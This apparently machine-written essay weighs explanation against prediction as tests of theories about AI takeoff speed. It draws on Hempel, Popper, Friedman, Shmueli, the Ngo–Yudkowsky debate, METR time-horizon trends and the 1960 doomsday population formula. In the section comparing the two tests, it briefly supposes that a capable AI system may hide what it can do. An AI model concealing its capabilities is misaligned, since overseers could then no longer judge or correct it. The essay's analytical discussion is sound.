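# Explanation and prediction as tests of theories about unprecedented technological change

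## What it means to judge a theory by what it explains or by what it predicts

Economists, computer scientists and philosophers have proposed theories about technological change on a scale that nobody alive has witnessed. Most of them have in mind transformative AI, meaning artificial intelligence that changes society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. They disagree most about whether AI will transform the world gradually or abruptly. They call the period in which AI's effects grow from modest to overwhelming the *takeoff*, so they often argue about whether the takeoff will be slow or fast.

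Nobody can rerun history with and without AI to test a theory of takeoff. We can therefore judge such a theory only by how well it explains what has already happened or by whether its predictions come true. These two tests don't always favor the same theory.

### Four positions on the speed of change

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI for more than two decades, expects a fast takeoff. He thinks researchers will eventually discover how to make a machine generally intelligent, and that more computing power and the machine's own work on AI will then make it far more capable than humans within a few hours to a few years. He compares this to the nuclear bomb, because no slightly worse nuclear bomb came first as a warning.

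Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, expects a gradual takeoff because people who can build something impressive could usually have built a somewhat less impressive version a little earlier. He turned this view into a testable prediction that world output will double over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that he gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

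Robin Hanson, an economist who debated Yudkowsky in 2008, divides economic history into eras of foraging, farming and industry, each with much faster growth than the one before. He expects AI to bring another such era. In his account, many people and firms, rather than a single machine, produce the change by building on one another's inventions.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the normal technology view in a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to spread and take effect over decades, as electricity and computing did, because organisations, habits and laws change slowly. A technology can be normal in this sense and still have large effects. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative but say that its pace is limited by how fast people and organisations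 change.

These positions differ on more than one question. Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree partly about how fast the abilities of AI systems will grow. Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument about social effects would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast, so a sudden jump in ability would not by itself refute it.

### How the two tests come apart

Suppose someone asks which view best explains history, and decides that the jump from apes to humans most needs explaining. Yudkowsky's account is that natural selection shaped human brains for chipping flint handaxes and outwitting other humans, and those brains happened to be general enough for nuclear engineering. Christiano admits that the case is awkward for him, but replies that evolution was not selecting for technology, whereas AI companies do aim at usefulness. Someone who finds that reply weak could reasonably conclude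 that the fast view explains more.

Now suppose the same person asks what world output will do next year. Yudkowsky's account helps very little, because he thinks the years before a fast takeoff could look ordinary. Regulators may keep useful but imperfect products off the market, and a capable system may hide what it can do. Christiano's view at least puts events in an order. World output currently doubles about every 25 years, or grows roughly 2.8 per cent a year. Christiano expects growth to reach about 19 per cent a year, which would double output in four years, before it reaches 100 per cent, which would double output in one.

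Anyone who wanted only next year's figure would do better to ignore both men and extend the trend line, even though the line doesn't explain why economies grow. It would be right in almost every year but, if Yudkowsky is correct, badly wrong in the one year that mattered.

The theorists differ in what they put forward for judgement. Christiano leads with an observable outcome. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that the core of their thesis is a causal framework for how AI and society affect each other, and that this core includes no specific impact. They also make predictions. Narayanan, for example, has predicted that there will be no discontinuity even if every task in most cognitive jobs is automated. He expects people to keep doing the work between those tasks because nobody can specify it well enough to hand over. By the newsletter's definition,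 a reader who rejected that prediction but accepted the framework would still hold the normal technology view.

### Explanation, prediction, retrodiction and accommodation

Four terms keep these matters apart, and a steep road that ices over in winter can illustrate all of them.

An *explanation* is an account of why something happened, usually in terms of the mechanism that produced it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* gives the example of police explaining that a car ended up in the hedge at the foot of a hill because the driver was speeding and there was ice on the road. A *prediction* is a statement of what people will observe, derived from a theory before the outcome is known. For example, a neighbour who hears that the temperature will fall below freezing overnight might predict that cars will slide on the hill before nine in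 the morning.

*Retrodiction* means using a theory to derive an outcome that has already happened. For example, the neighbour, who blames ice when cars slide off the road, finds a record of a hard frost in January 1987 and concludes that cars must have slid then too. *Accommodation* means building or adjusting a theory to fit facts its author already has. When a car leaves the same road on a dry afternoon in July, the neighbour revises the theory to blame either ice or tired drivers.

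Retrodiction and prediction overlap. In *Reintroducing Prediction to Explanation*, the philosopher of science Heather Douglas ties prediction to what the predictor knows, not to the date of the event. A neighbour's claim about the local garage's repairs in January 1987 can fail just as easily as a claim about tomorrow if the neighbour has never seen the repair ledger for that year. Researchers can also test a theory of economic growth against old records that its author never consulted. A separate dispute concerns predictivism, the view that a fact should count for more when a theorist predicted it than when a theorist accommodated it.

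### The thesis that explanation and prediction have one form

The most influential modern account of explanation treated explaining and predicting as almost the same thing. *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (Hempel and Oppenheim, 1948) begins with a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury column first drops, because the glass warms first and expands, leaving more room for the mercury. The column then rises, because the heat reaches the mercury, which expands more than glass does.

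That explanation combines statements of particular conditions, $C_1, \dots, C_k$, with general laws, $L_1, \dots, L_r$. The conditions are that the thermometer is a glass tube partly full of mercury and that it is now in hot water. The laws describe how glass and mercury expand and how slowly glass conducts heat. From these premises one can deduce the sentence $E$, which describes what the column did. Hempel and Oppenheim required that $E$ follow logically from the premises, that the deduction need the laws, and that the premises be testable and true.

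In this scheme, explanation and prediction use the same deduction and differ only in when someone carries it out. People explain $E$ when they already know it happened and then supply the premises, and they predict it when they derive it from the premises before it happens. Hempel and Oppenheim called this difference merely pragmatic and concluded that an explanation is not fully adequate unless someone who had its premises in time could have used them to predict the event.

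Hempel and Oppenheim knew that many everyday explanations fail their standard, because they don't give enough information to have predicted the event. "The car turned over because a tyre blew out at high speed" sounds like an explanation, yet nobody could have predicted the accident from the blowout and the speed alone. "Britain industrialised because it had coal" is also insufficient, since other places had coal too. On their view, such statements are at best the start of an explanation, and the missing laws and conditions still have to be supplied.

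What philosophers came to call the symmetry thesis contains two claims, which Hempel later separated. The first is that every explanation could have served as a prediction, and the second is that every prediction could serve as an explanation. If the thesis were right, asking which theory best explains history and which can predict what comes next would be the same inquiry at different dates.

### A barometer and a theory of evolution

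The barometer is a counterexample to the claim that every prediction could serve as an explanation. In *The Second Decade (1958-67)*, Wesley Salmon supposes there is a law that a storm follows whenever the barometer falls sharply. One can deduce the storm from that law and a falling needle, so the argument fits Hempel and Oppenheim's scheme. But the needle does not explain the storm, because atmospheric conditions in the region cause both. Similarly, sailors before Newton could predict the tides from the position and phase of the moon without knowing how the two were connected. An economist who extends the trend line of world output also makes a prediction without explaining the growth.

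Evolutionary biology is evidence against the claim that every explanation could have served as a prediction. In 1959 the philosopher Michael Scriven argued that the field explains what has evolved but does not predict what will evolve. A biologist can explain afterwards why thick fur spread through a population when the climate cooled. To predict it, the biologist would have needed to know in advance that the climate would cool and which variations would appear.

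In Scriven's medical example, paresis, a late form of syphilis, occurs only in people with untreated latent syphilis, so the untreated infection explains each case. Yet only about a quarter of these people develop paresis, so the right prediction for any one of them is that it will not happen. A theory can therefore correctly identify what caused an outcome even if the theory implied beforehand that the outcome was unlikely. The same could be true of a correct theory of the industrial revolution.

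According to Salmon, the evolution and paresis cases are evidence only against the wider version of Hempel and Oppenheim's thesis, which admits laws that hold with some probability. They don't affect the strict version, in which the event follows from the premises with certainty. But nearly all theories about economies and technologies deal in probabilities, so the wider version is the relevant one for them.

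Scriven also understated how much evolutionary theory can predict. Winther (2009), in *Prediction in Selectionist Evolutionary Theory*, cites an experiment that the biologist Richard Lenski began in 1988. Lenski founded twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from one ancestor and kept them in identical conditions. If natural selection is the main force, the populations should change in parallel; if chance dominates, there is no particular reason to expect this. Over more than 30,000 generations, all twelve evolved larger cells and lost the ability to feed on most sugars other than glucose. So the theory yields risky predictions when researchers can control the conditions, which nobody can do for a world economy.

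Most philosophers had given up the symmetry thesis by the late 1960s. Douglas thinks they went too far when they also stopped asking how explanation and prediction are related. She proposes that explanations are tools for generating new predictions, and that scientists should distrust any explanation that generates none. This seems a sensible part of the 1948 paper to keep, but scientists do not always work this way. Cleland, in *Prediction & explanation in historical natural science*, finds that researchers often accept hypotheses about particular past events without any successful prediction, and rarely reject them because a prediction failed.

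### Comparing rivals

People who judge a theory by what it explains usually rely on *inference to the best explanation*, which means accepting the hypothesis that would, if true, best explain the known facts. For example, someone who comes home to a forced window, muddy prints on the sill and a missing laptop infers that a burglar broke in. A string of unrelated accidents would also fit these facts, but it is a worse explanation.

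Judging a theory by what it explains has an obvious weakness, because some theories can explain too much. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), Karl Popper came to distrust Marx's theory of history and Freudian psychoanalysis because their adherents could always adjust them to cover any conceivable event. A theory's fit with the actual outcome doesn't support it if the theory would have fitted the opposite outcome equally well.

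The *likelihood ratio* turns that complaint into arithmetic. It is the probability of an observation on one theory divided by its probability on a rival. Multiplying the odds one gave the theories beforehand by this ratio gives the odds one should hold afterwards:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{observation} \mid \text{gradual})}{P(\text{observation} \mid \text{fast})}$$

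Suppose the odds start at two to one in favour of a gradual takeoff over a fast one, which is roughly Christiano's position. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that a year of ordinary economic growth has a probability of 0.90 on the gradual view and 0.95 on the fast view. If such a year occurs, the odds are multiplied by 0.90/0.95, or about 0.95, and fall from 2 to about 1.9. Confidence in the gradual view drops only slightly, from 67 per cent to 65.

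Suppose instead that world output grows by more than 10 per cent, and that this had a probability of 0.06 on the gradual view and 0.01 on the fast one. Although the outcome was unlikely on both views, it was six times as likely on the gradual one, so the odds in favour of the gradual view rise to twelve to one, and confidence in it rises to 92 per cent. The change in the odds depends on the ratio of the two probabilities, and an outcome for which that ratio is far from 1 is a *discriminating observation*.

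The formula does not include dates, so in principle it treats eighteenth-century growth the same way as next year's. In practice, old facts are harder to use, because a theorist who already knows what happened will find it difficult to say honestly how probable the theory would have made it.

### What "unprecedented" means

*The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2022) lists five technological transformations since 1770, from steam power to computers and the internet. It places the agricultural and industrial revolutions on a higher level because they changed the nature of civilisation in a way that electricity alone did not. Transformative AI would belong on that higher level or above it. The two revolutions are therefore loosely similar cases, but they differ in kind from transformative AI because ploughs and steam engines could not do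 research or design their own successors.

Two cases make a very small sample, but a more basic problem is that earlier regularities may not hold after a transition. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone quote the economic historian Joel Mokyr, who described the industrial revolution as a phase transition "in which the old parameters no longer hold". Hempel and Oppenheim's scheme requires laws that cover the case at hand, so a growth law that fitted the centuries before a transition may be a false premise for the decades after it.

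The decisive test of a theory about unprecedented change may also come too late for anyone to use. An astronomer whose theory gets an eclipse wrong can correct it and wait for the next eclipse. Transformative change, by contrast, is practically irreversible under Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's definition, meaning that no group could undo it even with the will, the knowledge and the resources.

When the test comes depends on which theory is true. If Christiano is right, everyone will see the four-year doubling while there is still time to experiment on weaker systems and involve governments. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the full pattern will take decades to become visible, but people can adapt along the way. If Yudkowsky is right, the evidence that confirms his theory will be the takeoff itself. As Astral Codex Ten describes that case, conventional opinion would still be that transformative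 AI was thirty years away when it arrived, and any technical safeguards would have to be finished already, without trial and error.

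## Deciding which of the two questions to ask

Anyone judging a theory of takeoff before the decisive evidence arrives must decide how much weight to give its forecasts and how much to give its account of the past. Economists, physicists and philosophers have argued for relying on each. Most of them had in mind ordinary science, where researchers can test a theory many times under similar conditions. Some of their arguments are weaker when the event will happen only once.

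### The case for prediction

The economist Milton Friedman gave the best-known defence of prediction in a 1953 essay, *The Methodology of Positive Economics*. Critics had complained that economists assume absurd things, such as that firms know their costs and revenues exactly and choose whatever maximises profit. Friedman answered that a theory should be judged by whether its predictions hold for the kind of event it is used to predict, not by whether its assumptions are realistic.

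Friedman gave the example of leaves on a tree. Suppose that each leaf deliberately seeks the most sunlight, knows the laws of optics and can move at once to any vacant spot. This is false, but it correctly implies that leaves will usually be denser on the sunny side of the tree, so Friedman would keep it. He applied the same reasoning to firms. Those that fail to maximise profit tend to go out of business, so the survivors look like maximisers whatever their managers believe they are doing.

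"As if" theories can fail when conditions change. If a gardener turns a potted tree round overnight, Friedman's hypothesis implies that the leaves will rearrange themselves immediately. A botanist who knows how leaves grow expects the old arrangement to last for some time. The philosopher Daniel Hausman later compared Friedman to someone who test-drives a used car and refuses to look under the bonnet. The drive would be enough if it covered every road the buyer will use, but it doesn't, so the buyer should also check the engine. Similarly, nobody has been able to test theories about transformative AI under the conditions it would create.

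Yudkowsky also wants theories to affect what people expect, but for another reason. He thinks a belief that rules nothing out isn't really about the world, so he advises asking what a belief rules out. Two people may argue over whether a falling tree makes a sound when nobody hears it, yet both expect a recorder left in the forest to pick up the same vibrations, so they disagree only about the meaning of "sound". The alchemists' belief that phlogiston causes fire also ruled nothing out, because they fitted phlogiston to each fire after seeing it burn.

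Yudkowsky's essay *Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation* includes a fable about physics students who touch a metal plate next to a hot radiator and find the near side cool and the far side warm. Some suggest convection and others suggest strange patterns in the metal, but the teacher had turned the plate round before they came in. The students could have given "convection" as their explanation just as easily if the near side had been the warm one. Popper made the same complaint about Marx and Freud, and Yudkowsky adds an arithmetical reason for it. Probabilities must add up to one, so a theorist can make one outcome more probable only by making others less so.

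This standard applies equally to prediction and explanation. A student who knew the heat equation could have used it to work out that someone had moved the plate, which would have explained something that had already happened. Yudkowsky requires theories to exclude possibilities, whereas Friedman requires them to get the outcomes right.

### How a false model can predict better than the true one

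Friedman allowed economists to keep a false theory that predicts well. The statistician Galit Shmueli went further and set out when a false model will predict *better* than the true one. Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, uses a standard result that divides the expected squared error of a prediction into three parts:

$$\text{expected prediction error} = \text{noise} + \text{bias}^2 + \text{estimation variance}$$

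Noise is the scatter that would remain even with the right model and exact values for its parameters. Bias is the error that comes from using the wrong model. Estimation variance is how much the fitted model would change with a different sample. A researcher seeking an explanation tries to get rid of bias. A forecaster wants the smallest total error, and will accept some bias if that reduces the variance by more.

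Suppose a baker owns two shops. One sells an average of 102 loaves a day and the other 98, and daily sales at each have a variance of 100. The baker doesn't know these averages and has to estimate them from a few days of records. The true model gives each shop its own average, while the false model gives both the same average, which lets the baker pool the records.

| Model | Days of records per shop | Noise | Bias² | Estimation variance | Total |
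|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate averages (true) | 4 | 100 | 0 | 25 | 125 |
| One shared average (false) | 4 | 100 | 4 | 12.5 | 116.5 |
| Separate averages (true) | 100 | 100 | 0 | 1 | 101 |
| One shared average (false) | 100 | 100 | 4 | 0.5 | 104.5 |

With four days of records, the false model predicts better, and it continues to do so until the baker has thirteen days from each shop. The baker would still be wrong to conclude that the shops are alike. Shmueli quotes a warning by Hagerty and Srinivasan (1991) against inferring that a model is closer to the truth because it predicts better.

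In Shmueli's analysis, a model that leaves out real causes tends to predict better than one that includes them when the data are noisy, the sample is small, the omitted causes have small effects, and the causes are closely correlated. The history of economic transitions certainly has noisy data and a small sample. A crude trend line could therefore predict better than a correct theory of growth for many years without refuting the theory.

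But the formula assumes that the new observation comes from the same process as the old ones. If the council closes the road outside the second shop and its average falls to 40 loaves, both of the baker's models fail badly. Someone who knew that the shop depended on passing trade could have predicted a fall, even with very few records.

Shmueli also warns against the reverse mistake of treating a good fit to past data as evidence of predictive power. She and a colleague searched 1,072 articles from two leading information systems journals and found 52 empirical papers that made predictive claims. Only seven built or tested predictions properly. Some explanations could never have served as forecasts because they depend on facts that become known only after the forecast is needed. For example, the barrel helps explain why a wine turned out well, but nobody can use it to predict the wine's quality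 while the grapes are still on the vine.

### The case for explanation

The physicist David Deutsch thinks that explanation is the aim of science and that prediction is mainly a way of testing explanations. In *The Fabric of Reality* (1997), he imagines an oracle that can predict the result of any experiment but never gives reasons. Engineers could describe a spacecraft to it and learn that the craft would explode on take-off, but they would still have to work out why and what to change. Explanations also help scientists choose what to test. Deutsch gives the example of a theory that eating a kilogram of grass cures the common cold, which would be easy to test but which nobody tests because it doesn't explain how grass would do this.

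In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), David Deutsch says that a good explanation is *hard to vary*, meaning that nobody can change its details without spoiling its account of the facts. In a Greek myth, winter comes because the goddess Demeter grieves while her daughter is in the underworld. A storyteller could replace Demeter with another god, or her grief with anger, and account for winter equally well. The myth was testable, since a Greek who sailed far enough south would have found summer in January, but a believer could have repaired it by adding a detail about where Demeter sends the warmth. The modern explanation, that the Earth's axis is tilted, allows no such repair because opposite seasons in the two hemispheres follow from the geometry.

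Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objects in *Deutsch and Yudkowsky on scientific explanation* that "hard to vary" seems very similar to simplicity, which the standard view of science already values alongside accuracy. Even "a god did it", which a defender of Deutsch might cite as a simple theory that is easy to vary, is no longer simple once it has to give the date of each year's first frost. The theory doesn't imply any of those dates, so a believer must add each one separately, and the full theory becomes as long as the weather record.

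Ngo's criticism seems right about the myth, but a trend line can meet one of the two standards and fail the other. "This quantity doubles every seven months" is very simple and may fit the record closely. Yet if the next few measurements come in high, a forecaster can change seven to four without changing anything else, because the trend line includes no reason for the seven.

Deutsch separates *prediction*, which follows from a good explanation, from *prophecy*, which claims to know what nobody can know yet. Thomas Malthus prophesied in 1798 that population growth would keep outrunning the food supply. He could see the growing population, but not the improvements in farming that later generations would invent. Deutsch thinks prophecy tends towards pessimism because people can foresee a problem more easily than a solution nobody has thought of. In his terms, extending a trend without explaining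 why it should continue is closer to prophecy, even if the forecast comes true.

### What Popper's argument rules out

The distinction goes back to Popper, who used it against Marxists and others who claimed to have found laws of historical development. He called their approach *historicism*. The preface that he wrote for the 1957 book edition of *The Poverty of Historicism* contains a short argument that they could never succeed:

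1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict by rational or scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. Therefore there can be no theoretical history, comparable to theoretical physics, from which to derive historical predictions.
5. Historicism therefore has an aim that it cannot achieve.

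The argument depends almost entirely on the second step. Popper defends it by arguing that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". Predicting a discovery in full detail would mean making it now. He meant this to apply to people, computers and whole societies of predictors, because none of them could obtain its own future results without arriving at them.

Popper acknowledged that his argument does not rule out every forecast about technology, so it does not settle the matter for people who study takeoff. He accepted that economists can test a theory by predicting what will happen under stated conditions. He argued that we cannot predict history to the extent that new knowledge may affect it.

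Even there, the second step shows only that nobody can state the *content* of a discovery beforehand. Someone who doesn't know the answers to a crossword can still predict that a friend will finish it by dinner. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that manufacturers would fit about 65,000 components on a chip by 1975, roughly a thousand times as many as they then could. He didn't have to know every technique they would use.

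New knowledge can still make forecasts of this kind wrong, because a discovery can change the rate of discovery. Popper distinguished laws from trends on similar grounds, because a trend lasts only as long as the conditions that sustain it. The part of his argument that remains is that any forecast of when a technology will arrive assumes that nothing people learn in the meantime will change the pace.

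That condition affects some theories more than others. Hanson expects another growth era based on earlier ones, and his theory most resembles the historical laws that Popper attacked. Narayanan and Kapoor rely mainly on how slowly organisations change, which depends less on future inventions, although someone could invent a faster way for organisations to adopt AI. Yudkowsky expects decisive discoveries but says little about what they will be or when they will come, which protects him from Popper's objection but also leaves less to check.

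### Ngo asks for advance predictions

In September 2021 Ngo and Yudkowsky debated in writing whether a theory can earn confidence without predicting anything new. They were discussing *expected utility theory*, which describes an ideal way to choose. The chooser multiplies the value $U$ of each possible outcome $o$ by its probability given an action $a$, adds up the results, and takes the action with the highest total:

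$$EU(a) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\, U(o)$$

Someone chooses in this way when they carry an umbrella on a 30 per cent chance of rain because getting soaked is much worse than carrying a little extra weight. Yudkowsky expects very capable AI systems to choose this way too, which is part of his argument that they will be dangerous.

Ngo asked what successful predictions the theory had made. Yudkowsky replied that there are few, because its deep predictions are "covered by shallow predictions that people made earlier". He compared it to evolutionary psychology, which implies that humans will enjoy sex. A sceptic dismisses this prediction as common sense. Yudkowsky thinks the sceptic has forgotten how different things could have been, since without evolution organisms would have no reason to enjoy reproducing rather than, say, rolling down hills. On this view, a deep theory mostly unifies what people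 already know.

Ngo agreed that fitting old data is important evidence. But evolutionary theory has also led to new predictions, and he expected the same of any theory as deep as Yudkowsky believed this one to be. Yudkowsky offered the predictions that people will want some things more than others, and that someone will look for a way round a regulation that stops them from making money. Ngo objected that any theory can make predictions like these. Yudkowsky answered that this is true only when people derive the predictions invalidly. Ngo replied that whether Yudkowsky had derived his own predictions validly was exactly what they disagreed about. People have often overestimated how strongly their existing data favour an elegant theory, and Ngo considered falsifiable predictions almost the only reliable protection against this.

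Yudkowsky responded that there are only two major examples of general optimisation to learn from, natural selection and human beings. He said people can either reason carefully about those two or profess humility while relying on unstated theories. He did say that detailed successes would make him more confident. He compared himself to someone lost in a forest who has worked out roughly where north is but shouldn't walk as confidently as someone with a map.

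Yudkowsky is right that an old fact can be strong evidence. The pleasure of sex supports evolution because most rival accounts of the mind gave no reason to expect it. His examples for expected utility theory are much weaker evidence. A psychologist who thinks people act from habit or follow rules also expects them to want some things more than others, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

Ngo made his best point in the discussion that followed. He was willing to let Yudkowsky trust his own intuitions, but asked what other people should believe if they don't have time to absorb those intuitions. These people also meet theorists who claim a deep connection between AI and capitalism, or between AI and symbolic logic. An impressive advance prediction would help them tell a precise theory from an evocative metaphor.

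John Wentworth, another AI researcher, then gave a prediction of the kind Ngo wanted. Bacteria can convert many chemicals into one another, often using energy. If they use resources efficiently, a biologist should be able to assign values to the chemicals so that the cell suppresses any reaction whose inputs have a higher total value than its outputs. Wentworth knew of no experiment that had tested this. Even if the prediction were confirmed, applying the result to AI would require an auxiliary assumption. Yudkowsky made a similar point about his own theory, saying that the proper question is how we know that a particular thing in the world resembles the abstraction.

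### A trend that predicts without explaining

Yudkowsky offered an explanation with few new predictions, whereas METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, has produced a numerical trend without a mechanism to explain it.

Its researchers timed skilled people on software and reasoning tasks and gave the same tasks to AI models. For each model they fitted a curve that relates the chance of success to the time $t$ that a person needs:

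$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{b}}$$

Here $b$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the model's *time horizon*. The formula gives one half at $t = h$, so the model has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a human that long. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about one hour, and horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) acknowledged that it was unclear how this growth corresponded to real-world effects.

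Twenty months separate March 2025 from November 2026, so the trend implied a horizon of $2^{20/7}$ hours, or about seven. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

The extrapolation correctly predicted that rapid growth would continue, and its forecast was within a factor of four after the horizon had grown about 27-fold. Anyone could have made the extrapolation without knowing how the models work. But it underestimated the speed of growth, since the seven-month line doesn't reach 27 hours until about December 2027.

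Measurement error probably doesn't account for the whole gap, although the horizons are rough. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a January revision of the task set, had human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), found that a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift a horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That would reduce 27 hours to about 12, still well above seven. The doubling times changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis.

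Multiplying a task's human time by the same factor may not always add the same difficulty, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute tasks are almost as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks, so a tenfold jump from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This could have made some earlier progress look faster than it was, but it can't explain the growth from one hour to 27 hours, which is all above 30 minutes.

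A forecaster could have come closer by using a different trend line. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* notes that the doubling time was seven months measured from 2019 but four months measured from 2024. Four-month doublings would have given 32 hours by November 2026. But a trend line provides no reason to prefer the recent years to the longer record.

The forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, faced this choice in January 2026. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recounts that the best model then had a horizon of about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised this to a median of 24 in case growth had sped up. In February a new model reached about 12 hours, with an uncertainty interval from 5.3 to 66, and by March she expected more than 100 hours by the end of the year. METR's November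 figure is much closer to her first forecast than to her second, although the change of tasks makes the comparison imperfect. As in the bakery example, a simple rule with a small adjustment did well on noisy data.

The line didn't show why the speed changed. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds that the speed-up is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check whether an answer is correct. Such checks suit *reinforcement learning*, a form of training in which developers strengthen whatever behaviour earns a good score. If reinforcement learning is the cause, progress should be slower where nobody can score the answers automatically. METR's November results fit this prediction. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff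 judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The mechanism behind the fast growth also affects how long it will last, and two plausible mechanisms lead to opposite predictions. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a post from early 2026, predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of spending on computing. A company can multiply that share many times while it is small, but not once it is half the budget.

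The other mechanism is AI's own contribution to AI research, which could accelerate growth further. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that the AI company Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and METR's guess that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the increase. Outsiders can't easily check these figures. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

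By November 2026 METR put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, which is still tenfold growth a year. The forecast slowdown hadn't appeared, but it could still come by the forecast's deadline at the end of 2027. The curve so far fits both mechanisms, so a forecaster can't choose between them from the curve alone.

The trend also doesn't show how far the results carry over to ordinary work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its tasks are self-contained, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire with little background could finish in two hours, whereas most jobs depend on knowledge of earlier conversations and existing projects. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own internal work. At an 80 per cent success rate, the benchmark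 estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Anyone using METR's trend to predict AI's effect on employment would need to explain this gap.

### Which purposes favour which criterion

A company deciding how much computing power to rent for the next six months should care mostly about prediction. It will soon find out whether the forecast was right, it can correct mistakes cheaply, and the process that produced the recent data will probably last that long. A simple trend, re-estimated whenever new results arrive, may well be more useful to it than a detailed theory of AI progress.

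A government that wants to change the outcome needs an explanation. It can't tell from METR's trend line whether limiting computing power would slow AI progress, or whether developers would make up for the limit with better training methods. The government is in the same position as Deutsch's engineers, who know that the spacecraft will explode and need to know which part to redesign.

Explanation also matters more the further a question lies from past experience. Someone asking what happens once AI systems do most AI research can't rely on a record from years when people did it. But a persuasive, mistaken explanation also does the most damage in these cases, because outcomes won't correct it in time. It is therefore reasonable to ask the theorist what the proposed mechanism implies about the present that rival mechanisms don't. The claim that progress is faster where computers can check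 the answers is a modest example.

Ngo's demand for advance predictions seems right for an outsider deciding whether to trust a theorist. The outsider usually can't tell a deep understanding of the past from a fluent story about it, but can check a dated forecast against what happened. The theorist may have good reasons for confidence that no forecast has yet captured, and can properly act on them. A researcher choosing what to investigate next may reasonably pursue a theory with no successful predictions if it explains a puzzle that its rivals don't.

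Shmueli recommends that researchers decide whether their goal is explanation or prediction before they build a model, and that they report how well the model does at each. Deciding first also matters for theories of takeoff, because someone who waits for the results can praise a favourite theory for its forecasts if they succeed and for its explanatory depth if they fail.

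## Checking how well a theory explains the historical record

Judging a theory by its explanations requires checking them against history. Theories of long-run growth illustrate this well because researchers have fitted them to estimates covering thousands of years and then applied them to a future unlike the past. One of these theories included a prediction for a specific day in November 2026, which has now passed.

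### A formula that fitted two thousand years

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, three researchers in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois, published *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026* in the journal *Science*. Biologists usually assumed that a population grows more slowly as it gets larger, because its members compete for food and space. Von Foerster and his colleagues thought humans might do the opposite, since people can communicate and join forces against nature. They therefore let the growth rate rise with the number of people, $N$:

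$$\frac{1}{N}\frac{dN}{dt} = a N^{1/k}$$

They chose the constants to fit 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and the 1950s. Solving the equation with those constants gives the population in year $t$:

$$N = \frac{1.79 \times 10^{11}}{(2026.87 - t)^{0.99}}$$

The typical error was about 7 per cent. The formula describes *hyperbolic* growth. In exponential growth every doubling takes the same time, but under the formula each doubling takes about half the time left before 2026.87. From 1960, the population would take 34 years to double, then 17, then 8, and it would double infinitely often before the end of 2026.

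The exact day was a joke. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, quoted in Gibbs (2026), *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, points out that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday and that the calculated date had a margin of five and a half years either way. But the formula did well for three decades. The following comparison with actual world population uses figures up to 1990 from Kremer (1993), *Population Growth and Technological Change*, and a figure for 2023 from Yakovenko (2025), *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*:

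| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.8 |
| 2023 | 47 | 8.1 |

Until about 1990 there were slightly more people than the formula predicted. *Stuart Umpleby's Website* lists two follow-up articles in *Science*, "Is Doomsday on Target?" (1975) and "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" (1987). The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the formula began to falter only around 1993.

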